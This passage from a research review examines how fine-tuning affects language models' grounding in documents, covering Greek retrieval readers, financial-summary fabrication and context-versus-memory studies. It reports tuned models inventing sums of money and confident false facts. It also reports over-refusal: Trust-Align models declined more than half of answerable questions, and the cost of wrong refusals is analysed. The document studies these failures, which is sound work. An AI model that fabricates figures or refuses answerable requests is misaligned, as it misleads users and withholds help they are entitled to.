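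Hosen then used official sources to check the most sensitive questions on which the judge had scored the two models differently. The tuned model made confident errors on four questions that the original had answered correctly. For example, it wrote that international students in Australia become eligible for Medicare, the public health scheme, after at least six months. They are generally not eligible and must buy private cover as a visa condition. The tuned model also described how to apply for a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Stanford, which offers no such degree.

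The difference comes from the original model's better answers, not from refusals, since the original declined or hedged on only two of the 50 questions and the tuned model on one. The counts of four and zero are not error rates, because the audit covered only selected questions, and the judge had mostly favoured the original on them.

The training data contained the same kinds of error. One answer stated that students who had lived in Australia for more than 12 months might be eligible for Medicare. Others gave entry requirements for programmes that do not exist, because the software that generated the questions had combined universities and degrees at random. A model judge checked a sample of 40 training answers and found clear factual errors in 11, or 16 counting less certain cases.

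The model could have absorbed these false claims directly, or it could have learned the more general habit that Kang and colleagues describe, of answering unfamiliar questions with confident specifics. The change from 12 months to six suggests that the model was not simply copying. Hosen proposes comparing the models on questions whose nearest training examples are correct, which could help distinguish the two explanations. If the tuned model still invents more on those questions, false training answers cannot be the whole cause.

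An automatic comparison with reference answers would not have shown any of this. The tuned model's answers were closer to the references than the original model's, with a BERTScore (a measure of similarity in meaning) of 0.161 against 0.098. But Gemini had generated both the references and the training data in the same way, so imitating Gemini raised the tuned model's score, even when it repeated Gemini's errors.

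## A Greek document reader trained to cite its source or decline

When a model answers from supplied passages, its developers can make a question answerable or unanswerable by adding or removing a single passage. They don't need to estimate what the model already knows, as researchers did in the closed-book experiments. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained their Greek document reader this way. After tuning, its answers were better supported and more often correct, but it still answered most of the questions it should have refused.

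### Building the training examples

Kirouane and Petrocheilos started from Nemotron 3 Nano, an NVIDIA model. Other language models wrote the training questions, each from a single passage (its "gold passage") in a collection of mostly Greek documents. The collection covered energy, law, finance and medicine, with some general text. A Greek-adapted model with 27 billion weights then answered each question using only its gold passage.

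Software mixed the gold passage with two to five distractors, passages from the same field that resemble the question but don't answer it. It skipped the closest matches, since those might contain the answer too. It then shuffled and numbered the passages. The training target was the answer followed by the number of the gold passage. About a fifth of the 40,000 examples contained only distractors, and their target was one of two fixed refusal phrases.

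An invented question about the capacity of a wind farm shows both kinds of example:

| Passages in the prompt | Training answer |
|---|---|
| [1] A nearby solar park produces 30 MW. [2] The wind farm's licence allows 48 MW. [3] A utility owns the wind farm. | "48 MW [2]" |
| [1] A nearby solar park produces 30 MW. [2] A utility owns the wind farm. [3] Another wind farm produces 52 MW. | "The documents do not contain the answer." |

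A model judge found that the passages supported 95.2% of the cited answers, and only three of the 30,903 citations were wrong. The judge also flagged 20.4% of the refusals as mistakes. As a check, the researchers gave it refusals from cases where they had removed the gold passage, so refusing was correct, and it flagged 23.5% of those. They concluded that most of the flags were wrong and estimated the real error rate at around 5%.

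Every answer in the examples also cited exactly one passage, so the model wasn't trained to combine citations, and the fixed refusals didn't specify what was missing. The 40,000 examples were only 16.2% of the training data, and most of the rest was general conversations in Greek, so refusals made up less than 4% of everything the model trained on. By contrast, the refusal-aware runs that lost so many correct answers on TriviaQA had used four refusals for every real answer.

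### Results on Wikipedia and on specialist documents

The main test used 4,946 questions about Greek Wikipedia, so it measured how well the training transferred to other material. It was also harder because each question came with 8 to 40 passages, compared with three to six in a typical training example. The gold passage was present for 3,712 questions and absent for 1,234. The original and tuned models received the same prompt, with instructions to use only the documents, cite them, and say plainly if the answer was missing. A change of prompt cannot explain the improvement, though it might in the Mayo Clinic study.

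| | Original | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted answers that were correct | 29.4% | 66.9% |
| Attempted answers that the passages supported | 25.2% | 84.5% |
| Unanswerable questions refused | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Answerable questions refused | 0.4% (16) | 3.4% (128) |

The first row makes the tuned model look slightly better than it is because it leaves out refusals. Across all answerable questions, the share answered correctly rose from 28.7% to 64.3%, while the share answered wrongly or only in part fell from about 71% to 32%. Refusals account for only about three points of that 39-point fall, so the model improved on these questions mainly by getting more answers right. However, the judge marked answers only as correct or incorrect, so a vague answer could have counted either way.

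Learning better Greek probably explains only part of the gain. On Belebele, a multiple-choice test about short passages, the original model scored 67.4% in Greek, and tuning raised this to only 70.9%. But the researchers did not train a version on the general Greek conversations alone, so they cannot isolate the effect of the 40,000 document examples.

The model's web page, KIEFERSA's *Sophea RAG Nemo3*, reports another test, with 800 questions on energy, finance, law and medicine. The tuned model refused 80.2% of the 187 unanswerable questions, up from 8.6% before tuning. The headline scores for correctness (61.0%) and support (66.2%) are lower than on Wikipedia, but correct refusals seem to earn no credit in them. If so, about 80% of the answers to the 613 answerable questions were correct, up from 41%, and the passages supported about 86%, up from 30%. The 80% figure fits the page's breakdown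 by passage position, in which the tuned model answered 76.5% to 84.5% of answerable questions correctly.

The tuned model may have refused more often on specialist documents because they resembled its training examples, since a model applies the refusals it learned to inputs like those it was trained on. The breakdown by position also stops at six passages, which suggests that these prompts were about as long as the training ones. Models seem to refuse less often when prompts are longer. When Thakur and colleagues gave 11 models ten passages instead of five, the average share of unanswerable questions refused fell from 56.8% to 51.7%. The tuned model may also have known some of the Wikipedia answers from its original training. KIEFERSA gives no false abstention rate for the specialist test, so it is unclear whether the model also refused more of the questions it could have answered from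 the documents.

### Right refusals and wrong ones

On the Wikipedia test, tuning raised the rate of correct refusals by 29.3 percentage points and the rate of wrong refusals by 3.0, a ratio of about ten to one. The test had three times as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones, so the ratio by number of questions is only about three to one, with 361 more correct refusals and 112 more wrong ones.

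If the passages cannot answer a share *u* of users' questions, tuning adds about 0.293*u* correct refusals and 0.030(1 − *u*) wrong ones per question. The added wrong refusals outnumber the added correct ones when *u* is below about 9%.

The costs of the two errors also matter. If a wrong answer again loses *L* points, each additional correct refusal saves *L* points, and each additional wrong refusal costs at most one. The savings are certain to cover the cost when

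$$L > \frac{0.030\,(1-u)}{0.293\,u}$$

| Share of questions that the passages cannot answer | Additional correct refusals per 1,000 questions | Additional wrong refusals per 1,000 questions | Penalty at which they balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 29 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 29 | 27 | 0.9 |
| 25% (the Wikipedia test) | 73 | 23 | 0.3 |
| 38% | 111 | 19 | 0.2 |

The top and bottom rows roughly match two retrieval systems that Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested on specialist documents. Their tuned system failed to find the answer for just under 5% of queries, and the off-the-shelf one failed for about 38%. Better retrieval therefore makes refusals less valuable, if the refusal rates from the Wikipedia test carry over.

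These penalties are upper limits because the model would have answered some of the refused questions wrongly. At its usual accuracy of 66.9%, refusing 112 answerable questions would lose only about 75 correct answers. The calculation also leaves out the much larger gain in correct answers, which puts the tuned model ahead of the original at every mix in the table. The calculation would be most useful for deciding whether to include refusal examples, but the researchers did not train a version without them.

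A prompt can also make a model more cautious, sometimes with a larger loss of correct answers. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts into condensed novels by Balzac and questioned four models about them. One prompt asked for the most logical answer, and a stricter one also told the model to admit when the text did not contain the answer. With the stricter prompt, GPT-5 mini's score for avoiding fabrication rose from 74.1% to 89.8%, but the share of stated facts it reported correctly fell from 96.4% to 90.3%. At the model's maximum input length, the stricter prompt lowered that share from 89% to 72%. DeepSeek V3.2 fabricated less with almost no loss, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed. The original Nemotron was also told to admit when the answer was missing, but it refused only 1.2% of unanswerable questions.

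### How an answer can be supported and still wrong

The tuned reader's correctness fell much faster than its support as the number of passages grew. The last column is support minus correctness, which is the smallest possible share of answers that were supported but wrong.

| Passages in the prompt | Correct | Supported | Supported but wrong, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76.5% | 86.1% | 9.6% |
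| 12 | 72.7% | 85.2% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 67.2% | 86.7% | 19.5% |
| 20 | 67.8% | 86.5% | 18.7% |
| 28 | 63.6% | 82.1% | 18.5% |
| 40 | 59.3% | 79.4% | 20.1% |

One cause may be that the judge's published prompt included the documents and the response but not the question. Suppose a user asks when a town's museum opened, and passage 7, a distractor, says a museum in the next town opened in 1962. The reply "1962 [7]" is wrong, but the judge can find 1962 in passage 7 and mark the reply as supported. The reader was prompted to answer briefly, which makes bare replies like this more likely.

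The tuned model's citations suggest that it sometimes answered from the wrong passage. KIEFERSA reports a citation precision of 73.4%, so about a quarter of the citations pointed to passages other than the gold ones. Checking the cited passage against the question would catch some errors that checking the answer against all the passages misses.

An answer that gave only one of several required facts could also pass the support check but fail on correctness. About 23% of the questions required the model to combine facts. On simple factual questions, 77.7% of the tuned model's answers were correct and 91.3% were supported. On the hardest questions, which required combining several facts, the figures were 57.3% and 70.2%. Training on answers that each cited a single passage may have contributed to this weakness.

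Adding passages makes the prompt longer and also introduces plausible wrong answers, so the Greek results cannot separate the two effects. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) describes a test that could. It puts the gold passage among 19 distractors that rank high in a search for the question, and then among 19 that rank far lower, keeping the total length nearly the same. If only length mattered, changing the distractors would make no difference. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) similarly fixes the length and varies the share of hard distractors.

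The position of the gold passage also matters. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that answers got worse with each added distractor, and that placing the relevant passages near the end helped. The original Nemotron did worst when the gold passage came late, but the tuned model did best then, answering 70.3% of questions correctly, compared with 65.8% when the passage came early and 65.0% when it was in the middle. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the model only once, so the new difference could be chance, and they conclude only that tuning removed the penalty for late passages.

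### English losses and a shared model family

The tuned model became worse at some English tests. Its accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, fell from 69.5% to 59.7%. On ARC, a set of science questions, its accuracy fell from 88.2% to 78.8% on the harder part and from 96.4% to 89.5% on the easier part. It improved on the other two English tests, which cover everyday reasoning. In Greek, it improved on six of eight tests, but its score on GreekMMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 59.9% to 54.4%.

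The researchers included some English conversations to limit such losses but did not test a version without them, so the benefit is unknown. The results also do not show whether the document examples or the general Greek conversations caused the losses. A developer whose users write in both languages would have to test the tuned model in each before adopting it.

The evaluation also relied heavily on one family of models. Qwen3.5-122B wrote the test questions and reference answers, and a version of the same model graded the responses. The model that wrote the training answers was also from the Qwen family, so the tuned reader may have learned a style that the grading model scores more highly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge that the same family wrote and graded the test, but they did not measure the effect. They had a model from another family, GLM-5.2, verify every question. People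 also checked some of the questions, but the number was not recorded.

A judge's bias toward models from its own family is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. Thakur and colleagues measured this bias in two judges and found effects of 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points, the larger for a Qwen judge. The Greek reader gained 37.5 points in correctness and 59.3 in support. Its refusal rates are also less exposed to this bias, because the judge only had to recognise a refusal, and the test's design determined whether refusing was correct.

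### Other ways to train with distractors

Teams that train readers with distractors often don't report false abstention. In *RAFT*, an influential early recipe, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on questions with one gold passage and four distractors. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which quoted the relevant passage and reasoned from it. In some examples they removed the gold passage but kept the correct answer as the target, so that the model would memorise facts from the field. Kirouane and Petrocheilos instead trained their model to refuse when the gold passage was missing. RAFT rewards the model for answering when its passages contain no answer, which could lead it to fabricate answers to new questions.

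Zhang and colleagues measured only correctness. Their recipe scored 74.0% on questions about software from Hugging Face, a library of AI models. A model tuned on questions and answers without passages scored 61.1% from memory and 42.6% when it received retrieved passages, so ordinary domain tuning can leave a model poor at using documents. The best results came from including a gold passage in 40% to 100% of training examples, depending on the dataset. *Domain-Specific Data Generation Framework for RAG Adaptation* (2025) later tested training with distractors on small Qwen models, but it scored answers by their similarity to reference answers, which doesn't measure whether passages support the answers or whether the model declines to answer.

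#### Training on false passages

The distractors in RAFT are irrelevant but true. *Finetune-RAG* (Lee, Lin and Tan, 2025) used false ones, training Llama 3.1 8B on 1,653 examples that each paired a genuine passage with a fictitious one written by GPT-4o. The target answers used only the genuine passage. After 20 training steps, the model's "accuracy" rose from 77.0% to 98.2%, or from 127 to 162 of about 165 test questions.

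This score is closer to support than to correctness. The judge saw only the genuine passage and failed any answer with details that the passage lacked. Its instructions stated that a partial answer should pass if it added nothing. Separate scores from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance and depth make it possible to see whether the answers became vaguer. The judge based relevance on how fully the answer addressed the question. In a run that marked the boundaries of each passage with tags, the scores changed as follows:

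| Training steps | No unsupported details | Helpfulness | Relevance | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 8.8 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 87.9% | 6.6 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 95.8% | 9.5 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 97.0% | 9.4 | 9.6 | 8.6 |

After four steps, the answers contained fewer unsupported details but were much less helpful and complete, which is the hypothesised trade-off. Two steps later, the trade-off had disappeared, so testing only the step-four version would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing the final one.

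Lee and colleagues included no unanswerable questions and report no false abstention rate. Every training example had exactly one genuine passage, so the model was never trained on a case where both were false. They also caution that GPT-4o's fictitious passages may differ from the errors of real retrieval. The model could have learned to recognise the style of those passages, which would be little help with an outdated hospital leaflet.

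#### Training a model to detect fabrications

Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, added a second training objective. They wrote questions about facts from sources dated after 23 May 2024, which were too recent for the models used to build the dataset to have learned. Each question came in two versions, one with the passage that held the answer and one with only similar passages. Four models responded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the fabricated tokens. On 100 responses, its labels closely matched those of one human checker.

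The researchers attached a small network, called a detection head, to a middle layer of the language model. For each token of a response, it estimates the probability that the token is fabricated. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda L_{\text{detect}}$$

where *L*_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, *L*_detect is the loss for labelling tokens as fabricated or not, and λ is 1. Both losses adjust the LoRA weights in the layers below the detection head. The language model therefore has to represent supported and fabricated content differently, which may help it avoid fabrication when it writes.

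Ridder and colleagues do not report false abstention, but readers can work it out from two measures that they do report. Let *d* be the share of unanswerable questions the model declined and *f* the share of answerable questions it declined. Half of the questions were answerable, so the overall rejection rate is *R* = (*d* + *f*)/2. The share of questions that the model correctly treated as answerable or unanswerable is *Q* = (*d* + 1 − *f*)/2. Subtracting one from the other gives

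$$f = R - Q + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The published F1 scores for Llama 2 agree with the rates this calculation produces. For comparison, Ridder and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 2 on reference answers alone, with no detection objective.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Responses with fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 36.2% | 9.9% | 57.0% |
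| Llama 2 7B, reference answers only | 74.8% | 58.4% | 43.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, with detection | 86.7% | 3.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, original | 87.5% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, with detection | 92.3% | 1.3% | 3.6% |

Both models fabricated less and declined fewer answerable questions with the detection objective. Training on reference answers alone reduced Llama 2's overall fabrication rate, but the model declined most answerable questions. Its fabrication rate on answerable questions rose from 43.0% to 60.9%. That is more than the share of those questions it attempted, so some responses must have both declined and contained a fabrication. The grader may have counted as fabrications any false statements that the passages lacked the answer.

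The detection objective may not account for all of the improvement. Only model-written responses have token labels, so the joint training probably used different text from the run on reference answers. The gains for the more recent Qwen model were also small, partly because it already made few errors. Ridder and colleagues scored answers for relevance and writing quality but did not compare them with reference answers, so a vague answer could pass if it was supported.

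#### A large loss of coverage

Trust-Align, which trains models to answer only from retrieved passages and otherwise abstain, shows the clearest trade-off among these document readers. Thakur and colleagues used their Minecraft questions to test two Trust-Align models and the Qwen2.5 models these were built from.

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on all answerable questions | Accuracy on attempts |
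|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | Not stated | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | Not stated | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% | 57.4% |

Accuracy on attempted questions barely changed, so almost all of the loss came from refusals. Part of the reason is that Trust-Align teaches models to refuse when the passages lack the answer, while the Minecraft test accepts answers from memory. But the Trust-Align models refused more than half of the answerable questions, and retrieval missed the relevant passage for only 9% of them. The original model scored 43.2% on the questions that Trust-Align 3B refused and 49.1% on all answerable questions, so the tuned model did little to single out the questions that the original got wrong.

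## Financial reports: fine-tuned models that go beyond their source

The document-reading models that learned to decline were trained on examples in which declining was the right answer. Li and Liu's financial training data included nothing designed to teach a model when to leave out a figure, and their tuned models invented sums of money in most of their summaries. Other studies show that tuning can make a model rely less on the prompt and more on its stored knowledge, which suggests how this can happen. Training a model to rely more on the prompt also carries risks, because the model may misread a passage or follow one that is wrong.

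### Invented sums of money

Li and Liu started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general model that already follows instructions, and tuned it with a memory-saving form of LoRA. They prepared three training sets:

| Set | Examples | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | About 1,000 | Synthetic summaries, key points and lists of risks in the style of company reports |
| B | 500 | Questions and answers about accounting and finance |
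| C | 2,000 | Calculations, such as ratios and growth rates |

The researchers trained one model on set A alone (called the "style-tuned" model here) and an "arithmetic-tuned" model on all three sets. Both models and the base model then summarised 240 short texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from 10-K filings, the annual reports that US companies submit to regulators. Half the texts gave firm figures, such as sums of money, and the other half gave none, though some of those included percentages.

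Software looked for three levels of fabrication, from the easiest to detect to the hardest:

- Level 1 is an invented amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion".
- Level 2 is an invented quantity without a currency, such as "3.3 billion".
- Level 3 is an unsupported claim that implies a quantity without giving one, such as "maintained stable debt levels".

The texts without firm figures give the cleanest comparison, because any sum of money in their summaries must be invented. The software found one in 0.8% of the base model's summaries, 96.7% of the style-tuned model's and 90.0% of the arithmetic-tuned model's. These are the level-1 counts for all four groups of texts:

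| Texts | Number | Base | Style-tuned | Arithmetic-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No firm figures, synthetic | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| No firm figures, real | 40 | 1 | 36 | 28 |
| Firm figures, synthetic | 80 | 0 | 47 | 76 |
| Firm figures, real | 40 | 14 | 36 | 34 |

Poor arithmetic does not explain the difference. The base model got none of 50 financial calculations right, even with a 1% margin of error, yet it almost never invented a sum of money. A separate model tuned only on set C got 32% of the calculations right within that margin.

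The overall fabrication rate rose from 82.5% for the style-tuned model to 90.8% for the arithmetic-tuned one, and Li and Liu also conclude from this that arithmetic training made fabrication worse. (The paper's abstract gives the second figure as 98%, which its tables do not support.) But the whole increase came from synthetic texts with firm figures. On the real reports, fabrication fell from 72 cases in 80 to 62.

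Li and Liu's control for the amount of training data, the model tuned on 3,500 style examples, is also inconclusive. Its rate was 26 points below the arithmetic-tuned model's, partly because it kept repeating a single sentence. They maintain that the repetition does not affect this gap, but they measure the gap from the lowered rate, so it must be too large.

### What the three levels can detect

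The base model's 14 flagged summaries of real reports with firm figures were false alarms. The model had copied the amounts correctly from the source, and the software flagged them because they were formatted as currency. Correct copying therefore accounts for nearly all of the base model's overall level-1 rate, which the paper gives as 5.4% in some places and 5.8% in others.

The same fault could have inflated the tuned models' counts on texts with firm figures. To check the software, two people labelled the summaries of 50 sampled texts. Where they agreed, the software had raised seven false alarms at level 1, six of them for the base model. It had missed only one of 88 real fabrications. Most of the tuned models' level-1 flags are therefore probably genuine.

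The other two levels are much less reliable. At level 2, the software missed 34 of the 73 fabrications that both people identified. Of those 34, 32 were in summaries of texts without firm figures, where the software recorded a rate of zero for every model. On texts with firm figures, the tuned models' level-2 counts in the detailed results equal their level-1 counts, apparently because an amount like "USD 3.3 billion" also contains "3.3 billion". Level 2 therefore adds almost no information about the tuned models.

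At level 3, the scores rank the models in the wrong order. The software flagged 17.9% of the base model's summaries and only 3.8% of the style-tuned model's. Li and Liu attribute most of the base model's flags to faithful paraphrases of phrases such as "remained stable". The software was supposed to ignore claims that the source contained, but it checked only for matching words. The two people also often disagreed at this level (kappa 0.451, compared with 0.883 at level 1).

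None of the levels measures omissions. The software can also fail to notice when a real figure is in the wrong place, for example if a summary reports a company's debt as its revenue. A changed percentage doesn't count at level 1 or 2, although it can mislead an investor as badly as an invented sum.

### Stock figures from the genre

One of the real texts reported that a chipmaker's data-centre revenue had grown by 142% and attributed the growth to demand for its processors. The base model's summary kept both facts. The style-tuned model's summary gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of USD 1038 million and a decline in operating income. None of this was in the source, and the summary mentioned neither the data-centre business nor the demand for processors, so it was both less accurate and less complete than the base model's.

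The same figures appeared in summaries of unrelated texts. "USD 3.3 billion" was in 37% of the style-tuned model's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" was in half of the arithmetic-tuned model's. The base model's summaries contained neither. Li and Liu call this "template injection". They argue that tuning taught the models what a financial summary usually contains (revenue, growth and cash flow) and typical values for each, so the models add any of these that the source lacks.

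This is consistent with how models are trained, since a model can lower its loss by learning the phrases and figures that recur across its examples. It also resembles the "blind guess" that closed-book models make about unfamiliar facts. But Li and Liu did not trace the repeated figures to particular training examples, so we can only infer that the model memorised them. They also do not claim that other training data would produce the same figures. A model trained on more varied examples might have repeated figures less often.

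The paper's statistic in support of this mechanism is weaker than it looks. Of the style-tuned model's 236 summaries that contained a stock phrase, 84.3% had a level-1 fabrication, compared with none of the four summaries without one. But many of the stock phrases are currency amounts, so on texts without figures the two measures overlap by definition. The repetition of exact amounts across unrelated texts is better evidence.

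The tuning improved some of the model's other work. In an automatic evaluation of ten texts per task, the style-tuned model's score on a five-point scale rose from 3.8 to 4.9 for extracting key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for listing risks. Its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6, a drop that a developer who tested only the first two tasks would have missed.

Li and Liu suggest adding training pairs in which neither the source nor the summary contains figures, much as the Greek reader's training included questions without answers. They also recommend searching a tuned model's output for any figure that appears in more than 10% of summaries. They did not test either idea as a remedy, and they studied only one base model, which has 7 billion weights.

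### How tuning can favour memory over the prompt

The style-tuned model wrote 13% even though the correct figure, 142%, was in its input. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, studied a related failure in instruction tuning, the general training that teaches a model to follow requests. They gave models passages that contradicted well-known facts, such as a text implying that France's capital is Lyon, and counted how often the models' answers followed the passage.

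When Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on TULU, a general instruction dataset, the share of its answers that followed the passage rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%, still slightly higher than before tuning. The fall began before the first pass through the training data ended, while the model's scores on standard tests were still rising. The same rise and fall occurred with Mistral and Pythia, and with two other instruction datasets.

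Goyal and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. The fall persisted when they removed training examples that named countries or capitals, so the model had not merely memorised the tested facts. It also persisted when they kept only the roughly 30% of examples that came with a passage or other input. The fall occurred even with SQuAD, a reading test in which the passage always contains the answer word for word.

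The researchers argue that the cause is training examples that the model can answer without the passage. If a prompt includes an overview of Lionel Messi's career and asks which country he plays for, the model can answer from either the overview or its memory. They measured how well the model predicted each training answer with the passage removed, and discarded the quarter of examples it predicted best. When they trained on the rest, the model's reliance on the passage barely fell, both for SQuAD and Alpaca, another general instruction set.

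They explain the timing with a simplified one-layer model. Suppose the input consists of a passage word *c* ("Bangkok"), a subject *s* ("Thailand") and a relation *r* ("capital"). The scores of the possible answers are

$$z = a_c v_c + a_s v_s + a_r v_r$$

where each *a* is the share of attention that a word receives, and each *v* is the set of scores that the word contributes. If the model already knows the fact, *v*_s strongly favours the right answer. If it doesn't, only *v*_c does.

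Early in training, the examples that need the passage have the highest loss, so they contribute most to the updates and raise *a*_c. Once the model answers those well, most of the remaining loss comes from facts it has already memorised. Raising *a*_s can lower that loss further, and this moves attention back to the subject. When a later passage contradicts a memorised fact, *v*_c and *v*_s support different answers, and the higher *a*_s makes the memorised one more likely. The proof relies on strong simplifications, but Llama 2's average attention to the passage also rose and then fell.

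When a model is trained on passages that contradict its stored knowledge, relying on memory raises the loss instead of lowering it. For example, a passage might give Lyon as the capital of France, with Lyon as the training answer too. Adding such examples reduced the decline in grounding, but only on tests that resembled them. Altered question-and-answer passages helped with altered biographies but did little when the model was asked to end a famous proverb with the wrong word.

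*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses a more direct method, adding a term to the loss that rewards attention to statements that conflict with the model's knowledge. The full system also filters out irrelevant statements, so the results do not isolate the effect of the new term. On questions whose passages contained several altered facts, Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match score rose from 22.5% to 87.7%. On SQuAD, it rose only from 46.0% to 53.3%.

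*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on text from the user, and proposes that models therefore learn to give such text less weight. This cannot be the whole cause, because models also came to rely less on user-provided text when Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned them only on examples that contained it.

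*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) shows that the effect of instruction tuning depends on the form of the evidence. In three model families, the instruction-tuned versions followed a brief false statement much less often than the base versions did, and more often gave neither the false answer nor the remembered one. When the false claim came in a coherent passage with supporting evidence, both versions followed it 88% to 100% of the time. A company report is more like the coherent passage, so instruction tuning may harm grounding less there than the tests with brief statements suggest.

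### Tuned models inside retrieval systems

Retrieval does not necessarily prevent a tuned model from answering from memory. *Studying RAG architectures and Fine-Tuned LLMs for The Energy Trading Regulations Domain*, Pellegrini's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, tested five open models on 144 questions about Italian energy-trading rules. The retrieval library lacked the documents needed for half of the questions. In the tests with retrieval, Pellegrini instructed the models to use only the supplied text and to decline if it lacked the answer.

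Without fine-tuning, the models often followed the instruction to decline when the library lacked the document. Gemma 27B gave five responses to each question and declined 283 of 360 times when the document was missing. It also declined 67 of 360 times when the library had the document, though in many such refusals the search had failed to find the relevant passage. The much smaller Llama 3B declined only 132 times when the document was missing.

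After tuning, according to Pellegrini, the models tended to answer regardless and often ignored the retrieved text, under the same prompt. Pellegrini blames the training data, which consisted mostly of questions with valid answers, and cites Goyal and colleagues' work as a further explanation. The evidence comes mainly from reading the answers. The average scores from a model judge are harder to interpret:

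| Version | Accuracy | Completeness | "Grounding" | Consistency across five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 3.55 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 5.13 |
| Untuned with retrieval | 3.99 | 3.55 | 2.92 | 7.97 |
| Tuned | 4.52 | 4.39 | 4.75 | 4.39 |
| Tuned with retrieval | 4.87 | 4.41 | 3.50 | 5.16 |

The judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, but not the retrieved passages, so its "grounding" score could not measure whether the passages supported the answer. It also marked correct refusals as poor answers. When Pellegrini rewrote the judge's instructions to credit correct refusals, the accuracy score of untuned Gemma 27B with retrieval rose from 3.97 to 5.72. The original scores therefore favoured the tuned models for answering questions they should have declined. The fall in consistency may have a similar cause, because a model that gives the same refusal five times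 is perfectly consistent.

One clear benefit of tuning was that it kept every answer within the length limit, whereas 526 of untuned Qwen 32B's 720 answers reached the limit and were cut off. This probably accounts for some of the tuned models' gain in completeness.

Pellegrini recommends that the system automatically decline to answer when no passage is similar enough to the question. This would catch questions on subjects the library does not cover, but it would be less useful when a passage closely resembles the question but lacks the answer, as the Greek reader's distractors did.

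*Fine-Tuning or Fine-Failing?* (Barnett, Brannelly and colleagues, 2024) found instead that tuned models gave less complete answers. The study tuned Llama 2 and Mixtral on 200, 500 or 1,000 question–answer pairs and tested them with five retrieved passages per question. The questions came from biomedical experts, Google searches and readers of research papers on language technology. A language model rated the answers for accuracy and completeness from 1 to 5. No tuned model beat its base model on either measure, and only one matched it, scoring 4.87 for accuracy on the Google searches.

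Many of the losses were small, but those on the research papers were larger. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 4.38 to 3.14 and its completeness from 4.55 to 2.35 after it was trained on 200 examples. Increasing Mixtral's training set from 500 examples to 1,000 lowered its accuracy from 4.04 to 3.28 and its completeness from 3.75 to 2.58.

Short training answers could explain why completeness fell further than accuracy, since the reference answers for the research-paper questions are often just a phrase or a yes or no. This is a guess, because Barnett and colleagues do not report answer lengths. They also do not measure support separately, and their "accuracy" score combines relevance, evidence and the absence of misleading content. The results therefore show the drop in answer quality that the trade-off hypothesis predicts, but not whether grounding improved. Barnett and colleagues add that differences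 in prompts and retrieval may have affected the results.

### Relying too much on the passages

A model trained to follow its passages more closely can still misread them. In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two errors that models make when a passage contradicts their stored knowledge. In an "over-confidence" error, the model ignores the passage and answers from memory. In an "incorrect-match" error, it uses the passage but takes the wrong answer from it.

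They tested two ways of increasing reliance on the passage. One was a prompt that told the model to give the passage priority. The other changed how the software chose each token, so as to favour the passage over the model's memory. Both reduced over-confidence errors and increased incorrect matches. The totals below add the two published rates:

| Question set | Method | Over-confidence | Incorrect match | Total |
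|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Ordinary retrieval | 13.6% | 5.2% | 18.8% |
| MuSiQue | Prompt | 9.0% | 6.4% | 15.4% |
| MuSiQue | Token choice | 7.3% | 14.3% | 21.6% |
| SQuAD | Ordinary retrieval | 16.4% | 7.1% | 23.5% |
| SQuAD | Prompt | 9.0% | 14.1% | 23.1% |
| SQuAD | Token choice | 9.0% | 16.4% | 25.4% |

The prompt clearly reduced total errors on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, but hardly reduced them on SQuAD. Changing how the model chose tokens increased total errors on both. On MuSiQue, this second method produced the fewest answers that ignored the passage but the most errors overall, so a developer who counted only answers that ignored the passage would have chosen it.

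Zhang and colleagues' own method, FaithfulRAG, requires no tuning. The model first writes what it knows about the question, and software finds the parts of the passage closest to those statements. The model then drafts an answer from these parts, judges whether they are sufficient, and consults the full passage if they are not. FaithfulRAG raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 67.8% to 79.9% on MuSiQue and from 69.5% to 86.3% on SQuAD. With Qwen2.5 7B on MuSiQue, a simpler prompt scored slightly higher than FaithfulRAG, at 78.7% against 78.0%.

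These tests treat the altered passage as correct, so they cannot show when a model should distrust its source. *Task Matters* (2025) found that repeating a passage's claim, or adding an explanation for it, made models rely on it more. This greater reliance helped when the task was to report the passage's content, but hurt when the model should have given priority to its own knowledge. In the surgical drain example, a model that always followed its passages would repeat the old leaflet's rule even if it had learned the current one.

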